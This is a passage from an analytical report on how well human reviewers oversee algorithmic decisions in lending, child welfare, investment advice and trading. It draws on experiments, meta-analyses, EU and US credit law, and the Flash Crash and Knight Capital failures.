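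Testing officers on files where the model is wrong half the time saves time, but it distorts their override accuracy, the share of their overrides that are right. Suppose officers correct 30% of the model's errors and wrongly override 2% of its right answers. In a test with 100 wrong files and 100 right ones, they make 30 right overrides and two wrong ones, so their override accuracy is 94%. In 1,000 real files with 50 errors, the same officers make 15 right overrides and 19 wrong ones, so their override accuracy is 44%. Schemmer and colleagues' experiment has this limitation because they selected reviews so that half of the model's advice was wrong, although the model was 86% accurate.

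The calculation also shows when review starts to do harm. Let *r* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *c* the share of errors that officers catch, and *s* the share of right answers they spoil. If all mistakes cost the same, review helps when

*r* > *s* / (*c* + *s*)

The threshold for these officers is 6.25%. With no change in their behaviour, they would improve on a model that is wrong 10% of the time and make a model that is wrong 5% of the time slightly worse. If they became less attentive as the model improved, they would also catch a smaller share of its errors, as in the missed-error calculation for the three invented models.

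The bank should then break the results down by type of applicant. Suppose that 24 of the 40 overrides in the first example involved seasonal businesses and only three of those were right, while 12 of the other 16 were right. The officers would have made 18 more wrong decisions than the algorithm on seasonal businesses and eight fewer on the rest. The bank might keep allowing overrides for other applicants and find out why those for seasonal businesses go wrong, though it should repeat the test before relying on a pattern in so few cases. It should also break the results down by race, sex and age, because human review may not remove bias. In the recruitment and lending experiment, professionals followed a discriminatory AI as readily as a fair one.

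### Reviewers who left the largest errors alone

*Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) reports two of the three comparisons, run with 292 participants, mostly students in Zurich. Participants predicted how American pupils had done in a mathematics test from nine facts about each pupil. They chose whether to get recommendations from a statistical model or another person, knowing that the two were equally accurate on average. Some had to submit the recommendation unchanged, while others could adjust it freely.

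People who could adjust the algorithm's predictions did so in 63% of cases, so they weren't simply approving them. But their final predictions were off by 18.0 percentiles on average, compared with 17.4 for people who couldn't make adjustments. Those who could adjust also felt more confident in their predictions than those who couldn't.

The worst quarter of recommendations missed the pupil's true result by at least 26 percentiles. Participants adjusted 60% of these, compared with 64% of the others, and their adjustments were smaller (9.6 percentiles instead of 11.3). Sele and Chugunova conclude that the monitors failed as an "emergency brake".

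Participants in the experiment had little chance to spot bad recommendations, because they saw only the information that the model had already used and received no feedback. A recommendation is badly wrong when a pupil does much better or worse than similar pupils, and often nothing in the profile would reveal this. The shop owner's loan was different because the bank statements contradicted the turnover figure. The result is therefore a strong warning about review in which the person has nothing to add, but much weaker evidence about review by officers who have documents to check.

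### Child-welfare staff who caught wrong scores

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers test the more promising case. When somebody reports possible abuse or neglect to the county's hotline, staff decide whether to investigate. From August 2016, a tool showed them a risk score from 1 to 20, and they needed a supervisor's approval to turn down calls in its highest-risk category. The county later discovered that the system had been calculating some inputs wrongly, often as zero, so staff had sometimes seen the wrong score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the staff's decisions with the scores they should have seen.

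Staff used the tool but did not follow it blindly. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, compared with about 30% of the rest. The outcomes supported their decisions. More than half of the underestimated cases they investigated led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

Staff were less good at resisting scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all calls that the tool placed in the highest category, and 57% of those it had placed there by mistake. The difference shows that they noticed some sign of the errors, but they still investigated most of the wrongly flagged calls. The need for a supervisor's approval may have contributed to this. De-Arteaga and colleagues found no sign that staff were more willing to follow the tool for black families than for white ones,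 or in poorer neighbourhoods.

Staff may not have realised that a score was wrong. If two calls have the same score but one is more serious, a person who listens to the caller and reads the family's records will tend to investigate the serious one anyway, which is still what a reviewer is for. De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that staff could consult the original records, which were correct even when the score's inputs were not, and that they had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. The study can't establish that either factor helped, and staff who join later won't have learned to decide without the tool. The findings are compatible with Eubanks's account of the same hotline, since people can feel drawn towards the model's estimate and still resist it in many cases.

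### Averages across many experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the review behind the worry that people make a better system worse. It covered 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, and measured differences in standard deviations so that different tasks could be compared. People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but did 0.23 worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI.

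The combination beat both partners by 0.46 when people alone outperformed the AI, but trailed the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. One of the studies included shows the contrast clearly, because it used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for different tasks:

| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

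Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves. Another reason is the base rate, since a more accurate system leaves reviewers fewer errors to correct and more right answers that they could wrongly change.

Later work qualifies this result but doesn't overturn it. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that, taken alone, the studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect in either direction. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analyzed the same literature and found that most experiments gave participants no chance to learn, for example by telling them whether their answers were right. Experiments that gave such feedback had somewhat better results, though the evidence is tentative. This matters for lending because such feedback is slow or missing there.

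The largest update, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covers generative AI and uses AI agents to search for studies and extract the results. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53. Only 171 of those results also had a figure for the AI alone, and there the combination scored 0.35 below whichever of the two did better alone. Almost none of the studies were in the earlier analysis, so the similar results are impressive, even allowing for mistakes by the agents. Combinations did better where people and AI handled different parts of the task. That supports dividing decisions between them, although the studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways too.

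### Why the results differ

Whether the reviewer has information the system lacks explains much of the disagreement. The hotline staff had the call and the records, while the students in Zurich had only the model's inputs. Schemmer and colleagues draw a related distinction between systematic errors, which follow a pattern a person can learn, and random errors, which do not. If all of a system's errors were random, a reviewer could do no better than always following whichever was more accurate, the system or their own judgment.

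Extra information also brings distractions, and the freedom to use it lets judges decide for bad reasons. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that a judge may see a defendant's remorse or gang tattoo, which a risk score leaves out, but may also respond to irrelevant cues or decide badly when tired. They find that American judges often override risk scores, that there is little evidence on when this helps, and that the scores have had at most modest effects on decisions. Green cites studies in which judges overrode recommendations to release defendants and treated black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

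*Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025), a study of college advising, suggests how an organisation might look for expertise that an algorithm lacks. At Georgia State University, five advisers used an early-warning system alongside regular meetings with 520 students. The study tested whether the advisers' actions were related to students' later results after accounting for the data available to an algorithm. If they were not, the advisers were unlikely to be using extra knowledge that mattered. By this test, about two in three actions plausibly drew on such knowledge, and the advisers' notes mentioned money troubles, career plans and personal circumstances.

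Schechtman and colleagues stress that passing the test does not prove expertise, because records alone can't show what would have happened without the action. Advisers were also choosing how to help students, which is different from correcting a prediction. But a bank could use the same method. If its officers' overrides have no relation to repayment once it accounts for the model's inputs, there is little reason to think the officers have useful information that the model lacks. The bank would need a way to handle refused loans, since they have no repayment outcomes.

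### Green's case against oversight on paper

Green surveyed 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machine, 14 stress human discretion, and seven require human input to be "meaningful". Green argues that most of the evidence suggests people cannot do the job these policies give them. Because everyone assumes they can, Green adds, the policies also make it easier for agencies to adopt algorithms they should have improved or rejected.

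The Loomis case illustrates this false sense of security. Wisconsin's highest court allowed judges to use COMPAS scores in sentencing as long as they exercised discretion, and it upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed it without the score. Green points out that a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so a score that changes none is useless. If the court doubted the tool's accuracy, it should have demanded a better one. Likewise, an agency that would trust its algorithm only if staff often overrode it should demand a better algorithm.

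Green wants agencies to justify an algorithm before they adopt it. An agency would have to show in writing that the use crosses no ethical red line, that the decision does not depend too heavily on individual judgement, and that the algorithm is reliable enough for the stakes. If people are to oversee the algorithm, the agency would test that oversight in experiments, first with lay people and then with the staff who would do the work. The public or an elected body would have to approve the report, much as the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, votes on new surveillance technology. After adoption, the agency would keep monitoring the system, including checking overrides for racial disparities.

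An opinion article in The Parliament Magazine, written while the EU's AI Act was still a proposal, similarly called for randomised trials of human oversight as part of the approval of high-risk systems. It said that a system should not go into use as it stands if oversight cannot prevent its biases.

The Allegheny and Georgia State studies are evidence against any claim that people can't oversee algorithms at all. Green acknowledges the Allegheny study as an exception, and both studies are consistent with the proposal, which only asks each agency for evidence about its own case. A harder objection is that waiting for this evidence also harms people, such as applicants whom an unaided officer wrongly refuses. Green would leave people to decide alone when decisions need a lot of discretion, but the meta-analyses found that people with AI usually outperform people without it. A limited trial,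 with a second check on every decision, would produce the evidence with less harm than either a ban or full adoption.

Review also has purposes other than accuracy. A bank could pass every test so far and still ignore what applicants tell it. To test for this, it can give some officers the bakery owner's file with the letter about roadworks, and others the same file with a letter saying that customers have left for good. If both groups refuse the loan equally often, what the letter says is making no difference.

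Public approval suits a government agency better than a private lender, which would need approval from a regulator or an independent validation team instead. In both cases, experiments before adoption come too early to measure complacency, which grows with months of good results, because the participants are new to the system and know they are being studied. A bank that passes in January should repeat the test in July with another 60 hidden cases that the system gets wrong, because its officers may have stopped checking carefully by then.

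## Lending and investment advice

Suppose a 64-year-old man applies online for a bank loan. He has left his job, and his severance payment will comfortably support him for the ten months until his pension starts. The form asks about wages and pensions, and he has neither, so the bank's system treats him as having no income and recommends refusal. A bank adviser describes a case much like this in *Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025), a study of consumer lending in Germany. The study draws on a roundtable with 13 experts and interviews with 19 people, ten of whom worked for lenders.

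### From the form to the refusal

People can first change the result when they fill in the form. In a branch, an adviser helps the applicant enter the figures correctly and may notice that something important has no field, but online the applicant fills in the form alone. One banker told Züger and colleagues that the online forms have no free-text field, so the bank never learns about anything the other fields don't cover.

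The bank then combines its own rating, based on income, spending and account history, with a score from a credit agency, usually SCHUFA. The agency's score reflects information such as missed payments, credit cards and current loans. Rules set by the bank's managers convert the combined rating and score into the traffic light described earlier, in which only yellow applications go to a risk analyst. The analyst can decide largely independently of the recommendation.

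The man's application gets a red light, so no analyst will see it unless somebody intervenes, as bank staff sometimes do. One banker recalled a home loan application from parents on parental leave that the system could not handle. An employee thought their situation made sense, and the bank processed the application by hand. Züger and colleagues call this "special case handling". In such cases the system follows its rules correctly, but its data lack the fact that matters, and the output doesn't show that anything is missing. Somebody who has talked to the applicant is therefore much more likely to notice the gap than somebody who has only the file.

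Staff also use their discretion against applicants. An adviser said colleagues in the credit department had turned down a sound business because the bank had once had a default in the same sector. A researcher reported that one lender would refuse a consumer loan if an employee had a bad gut feeling, even when everything else looked good. Both refusals would count as human control in a log of overrides.

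Some of the staff called the recommendation system "AI", although managers explained that it applied fixed rules and did not use machine learning. This misunderstanding matters in the man's case because officers who think the system has learned from thousands of retirements have some reason to defer to it, but they would have good reason to overrule it if they knew that the income field was empty.

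The interviewees were describing their own work, and they thought highly of experience and judgement. Züger and colleagues did not measure how often staff departed from a recommendation or whether the resulting loans were repaid. Their study is good evidence that forms miss relevant facts and that some staff can work around this, but it can't establish that the exceptions staff make improve lending overall.

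### When the score is already the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data-protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble cites the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. According to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, the right is a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if the applicant never invokes it.

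There are three exceptions. A lender may automate the decision if this is necessary for a contract with the applicant, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the applicant has given explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the applicant must at least be able to obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automation must contain suitable safeguards. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening the contract exception so that a lender could use it even where a person could have made the decision.

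Lenders and credit agencies long responded to Article 22 by arguing that the agency only calculated a score and the lender made the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected this argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA judgment. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after receiving negative information from the credit agency SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what information it held about her and how it had used it. SCHUFA gave her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that its customers made the decisions.

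The German court that referred the case saw that this would leave a gap. If only the lender made a decision, only the lender would owe OQ an explanation of the automated process, but only the agency had the information. The CJEU held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* reports that a low score led the bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases".

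An agency in this position needs one of the three exceptions to cover its scoring. It usually has no contract with the applicant, so it will probably need a national law or explicit consent. The referring court had serious doubts about the German provision, which regulated how businesses used a score but not how agencies produced one.

The judgment concerned the agency's score, but Züger and colleagues read it as also covering a bank employee who merely accepts a recommendation. The same reasoning applies, because if a lender could avoid Article 22 by adding an officer who always agrees, the article would protect hardly anyone.

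The judgment did not set a percentage at which a lender draws strongly on a score, and the refusal rate can be a misleading measure of the score's influence. Suppose a bank refuses 980 of 1,000 applicants with low scores. If officers who had never seen the scores would have refused 900 based on income and debts, the scores changed the outcome for about 80 people, but if they would have refused only 300, the scores changed it for about 680. A bank can estimate this influence by giving officers files that differ only in the score.

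### What an applicant can learn

It is hard to contest a refusal without knowing the reason for it. The GDPR entitles people subject to automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved", a phrase the CJEU interpreted in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) points out that her credit score was good. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, which did not help her understand the refusal.

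An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought CK should receive the data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her on each factor and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to list other scores from the six months before and after hers, so she could check the information.

The CJEU instead required the company to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, clearly enough for the person to understand which of their data it used and how. A complex formula would not satisfy this duty, because most people could not understand it. Telling the person how far different data would have changed the result may be enough. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give it to the data-protection authority or the court, which then weighs the interests on both sides. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment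 of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* summarises the duty as explaining the procedure instead of disclosing the algorithm.

For the man with the severance payment, this kind of explanation is probably better than the formula. From "We would have approved the loan if you had reported a monthly pension of €1,600", he would learn exactly which fact the bank is missing. The expert's list, however, would have let CK check whether the explanation was true. Under the judgment, most applicants have to rely on an authority or a court to check this for them.

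### The right to ask for a person

The GDPR's protections for automated decisions apply only to decisions based *solely* on automated processing, so a lender with a genuine human reviewer may owe the applicant less explanation than a lender with none. The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, (EU) 2023/2225, largely avoids this problem because it covers any creditworthiness assessment that *involves* automated processing of personal data. Its rules have applied since 20 November 2026 through the national laws that implement it.

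Under Article 18 of the directive, the consumer can request human intervention. The lender must then clearly explain the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing, let the consumer express a point of view, and review both the assessment and the loan decision if the consumer asks. A lender that refuses an application must tell the consumer about the automated processing, the right to a human assessment and the procedure for contesting the decision.

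The man could therefore reply that his pension starts in ten months and ask for a person to review the refusal. But the directive does not specify what the reviewer must read, how long the review should take, or whether the reviewer may be the officer who signed the refusal. A bank could formally comply by having someone look at the same empty income field again.

The directive also covers only consumers, and generally only loans of up to €100,000. It would not help the bakery owner, who wanted to borrow for a business. The GDPR protects natural persons, so it still applies if the owner trades under their own name, but it generally does not protect a company that applies for a loan. A small firm whose sales fell because of roadworks may need a hearing as much as any consumer, so a bank has good reason to offer both the same review.

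The following table traces the man's application through a bank in the EU.

| Stage | Who could change the result | What the law requires |
|---|---|---|
| Form | A branch adviser, or only the applicant if the form is online | Accurate personal data |
| Agency score | Agency staff, if the applicant disputes the data | A valid exception under Article 22 and an explanation, if the lender draws strongly on the score |
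| Red or green light | An adviser who has permission to deviate | The same for the bank, unless a person has real influence on the decision |
| Yellow light | A risk analyst | Usually no Article 22 safeguards if the analyst really decides |
| Refusal | A reviewer, if the applicant asks | Notice of the automated processing, an explanation, a chance to reply and a review |

None of these rights would have protected the shop owner whose turnover had an extra zero, who had no refusal to contest.

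### The AI Act, Britain and America

The EU's AI Act classifies AI systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, though awareness does little to prevent it. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk requirements for credit scoring to 2 December 2027.

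Article 14 of the AI Act concerns what an overseer *can* do, and does not require a person to examine each loan. It may not apply to the traffic-light systems that Züger and colleagues describe, because the Act's preamble excludes software that only carries out rules defined by people. The GDPR makes no such distinction, so a lender that uses fixed rules can already be subject to its Article 22. If the lender replaces those rules with machine learning, it may take on duties under the AI Act as well. Bank supervisors also have their own expectations for how banks manage models.

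The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Britain's version of Article 22, and its main data-protection provisions took effect in February 2026. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act does not define "meaningful", though ministers can make regulations about it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, which includes credit scoring. British lenders can automate decisions more freely than EU lenders, unless they use sensitive data such as health records. They must still tell people about significant automated decisions and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

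The American rule is narrower but more concrete. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally gives a lender 30 days from receiving a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. The applicant is entitled to the specific principal reasons for a refusal. Citing the lender's internal policy or saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. The rule also covers business credit, although the procedure depends on the firm's size, so an American bakery owner could learn that falling turnover was the reason for a refusal.

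Regulation B gives the applicant no general right to have a person reconsider the decision. The bakery owner could explain about the roadworks, but the bank would not have to consider the explanation. The European rules for consumers give applicants a right to reply but leave lenders more room to be vague about their reasons. A bank that wants its review to work should give a specific reason and assign a person who must consider the applicant's reply.

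### Fair and discriminatory advice

A reviewer who can change a decision may also discriminate, or fail to notice that the system does. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment with recruitment and lending professionals mentioned earlier, in which the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested both possibilities. The Centre first recruited 528 people in Germany and Italy to act as applicants. For the lending part, each applicant received 100 points, worth €4.30, which an investment turned into 300. The applicants then chose how much, if any, to return to the lender.

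The researchers trained two kinds of model on the results. The discriminatory AI used gender and nationality along with age, education, income and an interview score, and it favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The fair AI left out gender and nationality. 1,411 professionals, about half of them from banking, each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. They worked alone, with the fair AI or with the discriminatory one, and their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants performed. The researchers told those with an AI which kind it was.

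The professionals largely ignored both, and to about the same extent. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, when tossing a coin would have given 50%. The bankers' results, in points repaid for every 100 lent, suffered accordingly:

| | No AI | Discriminatory AI | Fair AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants the bankers chose | 109.1 | 109.8 | 107.2 |
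| Applicants the AI recommended | – | 119.8 | 114.9 |

Bankers without AI did no better than chance, and having an AI did not help them. The table probably overstates the models' performance, because the researchers had no separate group of applicants on which to test them. But it does indicate that leaving out gender and nationality lowered performance by about five points in this setting. The applicants chosen by the resulting fair AI still repaid more than those the bankers chose.

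When professionals chose without AI between a woman and a man who were otherwise similar, they chose the woman about 54% of the time. They were also about 3.5 percentage points less likely to choose an applicant from the other country. These averages combine both professions, and the bankers alone did not discriminate significantly by gender or nationality.

These initial biases were small, so even advice that people mostly ignored could change them. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a shorter paper on the experiment, reports that the advantage for women disappeared with the fair AI and became a disadvantage with the discriminatory one, which also led people to choose fewer Italians. The full report finds that the advantage for women reversed mainly among male professionals. The fair AI did not remove German professionals'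 bias against Italians.

The experiment is poor evidence that professionals defer to machines. The participants gave too little weight to accurate advice and failed to filter out the discriminatory part of it. They rated both kinds of AI as equally fair, so they seem not to have noticed the difference. How much they said they had relied on the AI was unrelated to how much they had actually relied on it.

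The professionals had less information than a real loan officer would. They saw only the six facts that the discriminatory AI used, with no documents and nobody to question, so they had little basis for a good override. There were also only a few euros at stake. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, people said they could judge individual cases better than an AI, but wanted guidance on when to override it and feedback on whether they had been right. Since participants also put their employer's interests first, a bank that wants its officers to resist discrimination will have to make that part of the job.

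People can make an algorithm's results fairer when they have something to add. NERDS, a research group at the IT University of Copenhagen, compared lists of job candidates made by recruiters, by an AI and by the two together. The recruiters' lists were fairer by gender than the AI's, and the fairest came from recruiters who looked at the AI's suggestions and then searched for more candidates themselves. Loan officers can't search for more applicants, but they can look for more facts about the person who applied.

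### A banker's final say on investment advice

Customers make the final decision about investment advice. A banker who reviews the advice may change the recommendation, and the banker's involvement may also affect whether the customer follows it. Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, measured both effects at one of Germany's largest savings banks, which was considering whether to let customers invest in personal loans.

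The researchers trained a model on more than a million past loans to predict which borrowers would default. Its predictions were correct for 73% of loans not used in training. Then 27 bankers each assessed ten loans, saw the model's risk rating for each, and made a final recommendation. They earned €10 for each correct recommendation in a small random selection. Their final recommendations agreed with the model's in 70% of cases.

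The bankers' judgement made no clear difference to the quality of the advice. Their advice was three percentage points less accurate than the model's, a gap that chance could explain. Yang and colleagues reasonably conclude that giving bankers the final say did not compromise the advice, but it didn't improve it either. With only 27 bankers and 24 loans, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect in either direction. The bankers also had the same seven facts about each loan as the model, so they could not add what an adviser learns from talking to a borrower.

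In the second stage, the researchers approached customers in two branches. Each customer decided whether to invest €100 in each of ten loans, received advice and decided again. At least a tenth of the customers would be paid according to one of their decisions. The analysis covered 130 people, who were told that their advice came from an AI, a banker working with an AI, or a banker alone. The advice labelled as a banker's was the same as the joint advice, with the AI's role left out.

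For four of the loans, the AI and the banker with AI gave identical advice. Customers' final decisions matched that advice 79.2% of the time when they thought a banker had been involved and 68.3% when they thought it came from the AI alone. Across all ten loans, after adjusting for differences in the advice and the customers, a banker's involvement raised agreement by 15.5 percentage points. The increase was 21.3 points for riskier loans and a statistically insignificant 9.4 points for safer ones.

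Customers followed the advice about as often when told only about the banker, so the combination of two kinds of expertise does not seem to have impressed them. In a later online experiment, 87 participants received identical advice and were told it was right about 70% of the time, whoever gave it. They still followed it somewhat more when a banker had taken part. Yang and colleagues attribute the effect mainly to emotional trust, or feeling more comfortable with advice from a person, rather than to a belief that the advice was more accurate.

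Customers' payoffs were about 45% higher with the banker than with the AI alone. Yang and colleagues calculated this on a logarithmic scale, which gives a lot of weight to avoiding near-total losses, so the average gain in euros may have been quite different. Customers gained by following the advice more closely because both kinds were right on seven of the ten loans. If the advice had been right on only three, the extra trust would have cost them money, a risk Yang and colleagues warn about.

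A bank could therefore get customers to follow an AI's recommendations just by putting a banker's name on them. People were similarly more willing to use a model when they could slightly adjust its forecasts, but here the banker's involvement reassures the customer. A bank should mention a banker's involvement only if the banker examined the advice and could change it. It should also tell customers how often the advice has been right, and check whether the banker's changes improve it. If they don't, the bank may still want bankers to explain the advice and answer questions, but it should not call this a quality check.

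### Who should review a refusal, and with what

The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment and the bankers at the savings bank had no information beyond the model's inputs, and neither group improved on the model's recommendations. The adviser who recognised the value of a severance payment did have additional information. A bank should therefore design its review to gather new facts, and the applicant is the most likely source of them.

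The simplest change is to the application form, which should let applicants tick "my situation does not fit these questions", add a few lines and attach a document. A person would review these applications before the bank refused them, so the man with the severance payment would in effect get a yellow light instead of a red one. Some people will tick the box hoping for better treatment, but the bank can limit the extra work by asking for evidence. A reviewer could read the man's pension notice and the letter from his former employer in a few minutes.

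The bank should also give its reason before the refusal becomes final. The reason should be specific enough for the applicant to give a useful reply, such as "You reported no income from work or a pension" rather than "your credit score was too low". If the score came from an agency, the reviewer needs to know which entries lowered it. Otherwise the reviewer cannot tell when a debt belongs to someone else with a similar name.

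Reviewing loan refusals on request need not take much staff time. Suppose a bank refuses 3,000 consumer loans a year and one refused applicant in ten asks for a review. At half an hour each, the reviews would take 150 hours, or about a month of one officer's time. Spreading those hours over all 3,000 refusals would allow three minutes for each, which is too little to establish anything new. But people who know their rights and write confidently are more likely to ask, so the bank should also review a random sample of the other refusals.

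The reviewer should have the authority to approve the loan and should not be the officer who handled the refusal. A risk analyst may be a better choice than a branch adviser, since analysts already make largely independent decisions on yellow cases. An adviser who has met the applicant can still write down what they learned for the reviewer. The reviewer should read the applicant's reply and documents before looking at the score. The reviewer should not see the applicant's gender or nationality unless they need to, because a person can use this information even if the model leaves it out.

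For a loan application, the one-line note described earlier on what the model missed might read "severance payment covers ten months; pension confirmed from March". A bad feeling about the applicant or a memory of one default in the same sector would not qualify. This rule also gives officers the guidance on overriding that professionals asked for in the Joint Research Centre's interviews. The bank can then compare how often reviewers accept such facts from men and women, or from Germans and foreigners, and track whether borrowers repay the approved loans.

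If the same fact is repeatedly missing from applications, the bank should change the form or the rules. A new field for severance payments would help later applicants in the man's position, including those who would never have asked for a review.

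## Trading systems and AI agents in banks

Unlike a loan officer, someone monitoring a trading system usually can't set a doubtful case aside until morning. Banks and brokers have faced this problem for years, and regulators have reconstructed some of their worst failures almost minute by minute. The same problem now arises with AI agents that move money or write to customers.

When a system acts faster than a person can judge, people have to exercise most of their control before or after it acts. Beforehand, they can set limits, such as the largest order the system may send or the largest position it may build up, and arrange for trading to pause automatically when something unusual happens. Once a fault appears, they can use a kill switch, which cancels outstanding orders and blocks new ones. Afterwards, they can reverse some of the damage, compensate people who lost money and fix the cause.

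The damage depends on speed and time:

unwanted trades = trades per minute × minutes until somebody stops the system

Those minutes include noticing the fault, deciding what to do and doing it. Training might shorten them, but a limit that the software enforces caps the total however fast the system trades and however long people take to react.

### The five-second pause

On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about 36 minutes, in what became known as the Flash Crash. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes the official account by staff of the two American market regulators, the CFTC and the SEC. According to that account, at 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 share index), worth about $4.1 billion. It used an algorithm set to sell at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading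 volume, regardless of price or time.

The 9% rule let the algorithm sell faster just as willing buyers were disappearing, though it looks cautious because it keeps the seller small compared with the market. During the crash, trading volume per minute was nearly eight times its level earlier in the day, so the rule allowed the algorithm to sell nearly eight times as many contracts per minute. A minimum price set beforehand would have stopped the selling.

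By 2:45:28 the contract had fallen 5.1%, and the number of buy orders waiting in the market had dropped to less than 1% of that morning's level. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then halted trading in the contract for five seconds. Prices stabilised when trading resumed, and the contract rose 6.4% over the next 23 minutes.

The five-second pause was too short for anyone to investigate, but it stopped selling and gave buyers a chance to return. The regulators' staff, quoted by the journalist Kevin Drum (2010), describe selling pressure easing and buying interest increasing. The timing is persuasive evidence that the pause caused the recovery, though one case can't prove it. Kirilenko and colleagues recommend more pauses of this kind. Exchanges would trigger them automatically when buy and sell orders are badly out of balance, then reopen in a coordinated way.

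The pause covered only the futures contract. Some shares and funds kept falling, and between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. more than 20,000 trades were made at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. Exchanges later cancelled these trades. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, the fund company's algorithm also kept selling until 2:51, by which time the market was rising. A pause in the market gives an algorithm's owner a moment to switch it off, but the algorithm keeps running unless someone does.

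FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an advisory committee thought the safeguard had worked well but that its five-second pause might be too short after major news. A short pause helps when prices fall because buyers are briefly missing, but it helps much less when everybody has a good reason to sell.

### Knight Capital and the fix that made things worse

The fund company's algorithm followed its users' instructions, but two years later a fault at the broker Knight Capital produced trades that nobody had asked for. Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in shares listed in the United States. On 1 August 2012, its order router, the software that sends customers' orders to the market, made over 4 million of these trades in about 45 minutes.

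The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the fault to an update a few days earlier. Knight was installing new code on the router's eight servers, but a technician missed one, and nobody checked. That server still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a setting that had once activated the old code, so orders carrying that setting started the old code on the eighth server.

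The old code split a customer's order into smaller ones and was supposed to stop once the customer's order was filled. But in 2005 Knight had moved the function that counted the shares and had not retested the code, so the server kept sending orders. After processing 212 customer orders, Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold another $3.15 billion short. It lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million for every minute the fault lasted.

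Starting at 8:01 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that named the old code. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. When the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account. But the account mixed trades from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where the position came from. Their monitoring screen didn't show the account's limit, and it lagged when trading was heavy.

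Knight's technology staff then tried to find the fault while the router was still connected to the market. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which left the old code active there too and made the problem worse. The SEC concluded that Knight had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

When a trading system may be faulty, disconnecting it before diagnosing the problem usually risks less money than leaving it running. Suppose that finding a fault takes half an hour and that halting for that long costs a broker $3 million in lost business. At Knight's rate of loss, trading through that half hour would cost about $300 million if the fault were real. The broker should then halt whenever the chance of a real fault is above 1%. Staff under pressure are unlikely to do this calculation, so the firm has to do it in advance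 and write down what triggers a halt.

Knight had given the account a limit of $2 million but had not linked it to any control that could stop orders. An enforced limit would have stopped them without anyone having to make a decision. Unwanted positions grew by about $148 million a minute on average, and at that rate they would have reached the limit in about a second. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies of one trading group, so it is hard to argue that the technology was out of reach.

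The firm tried to repair the program by going back to the previous version, which is a standard remedy, but that version contained the fault. A firm can't count on a fallback for recovery until it has tested it.

### Citigroup and the 711 warnings

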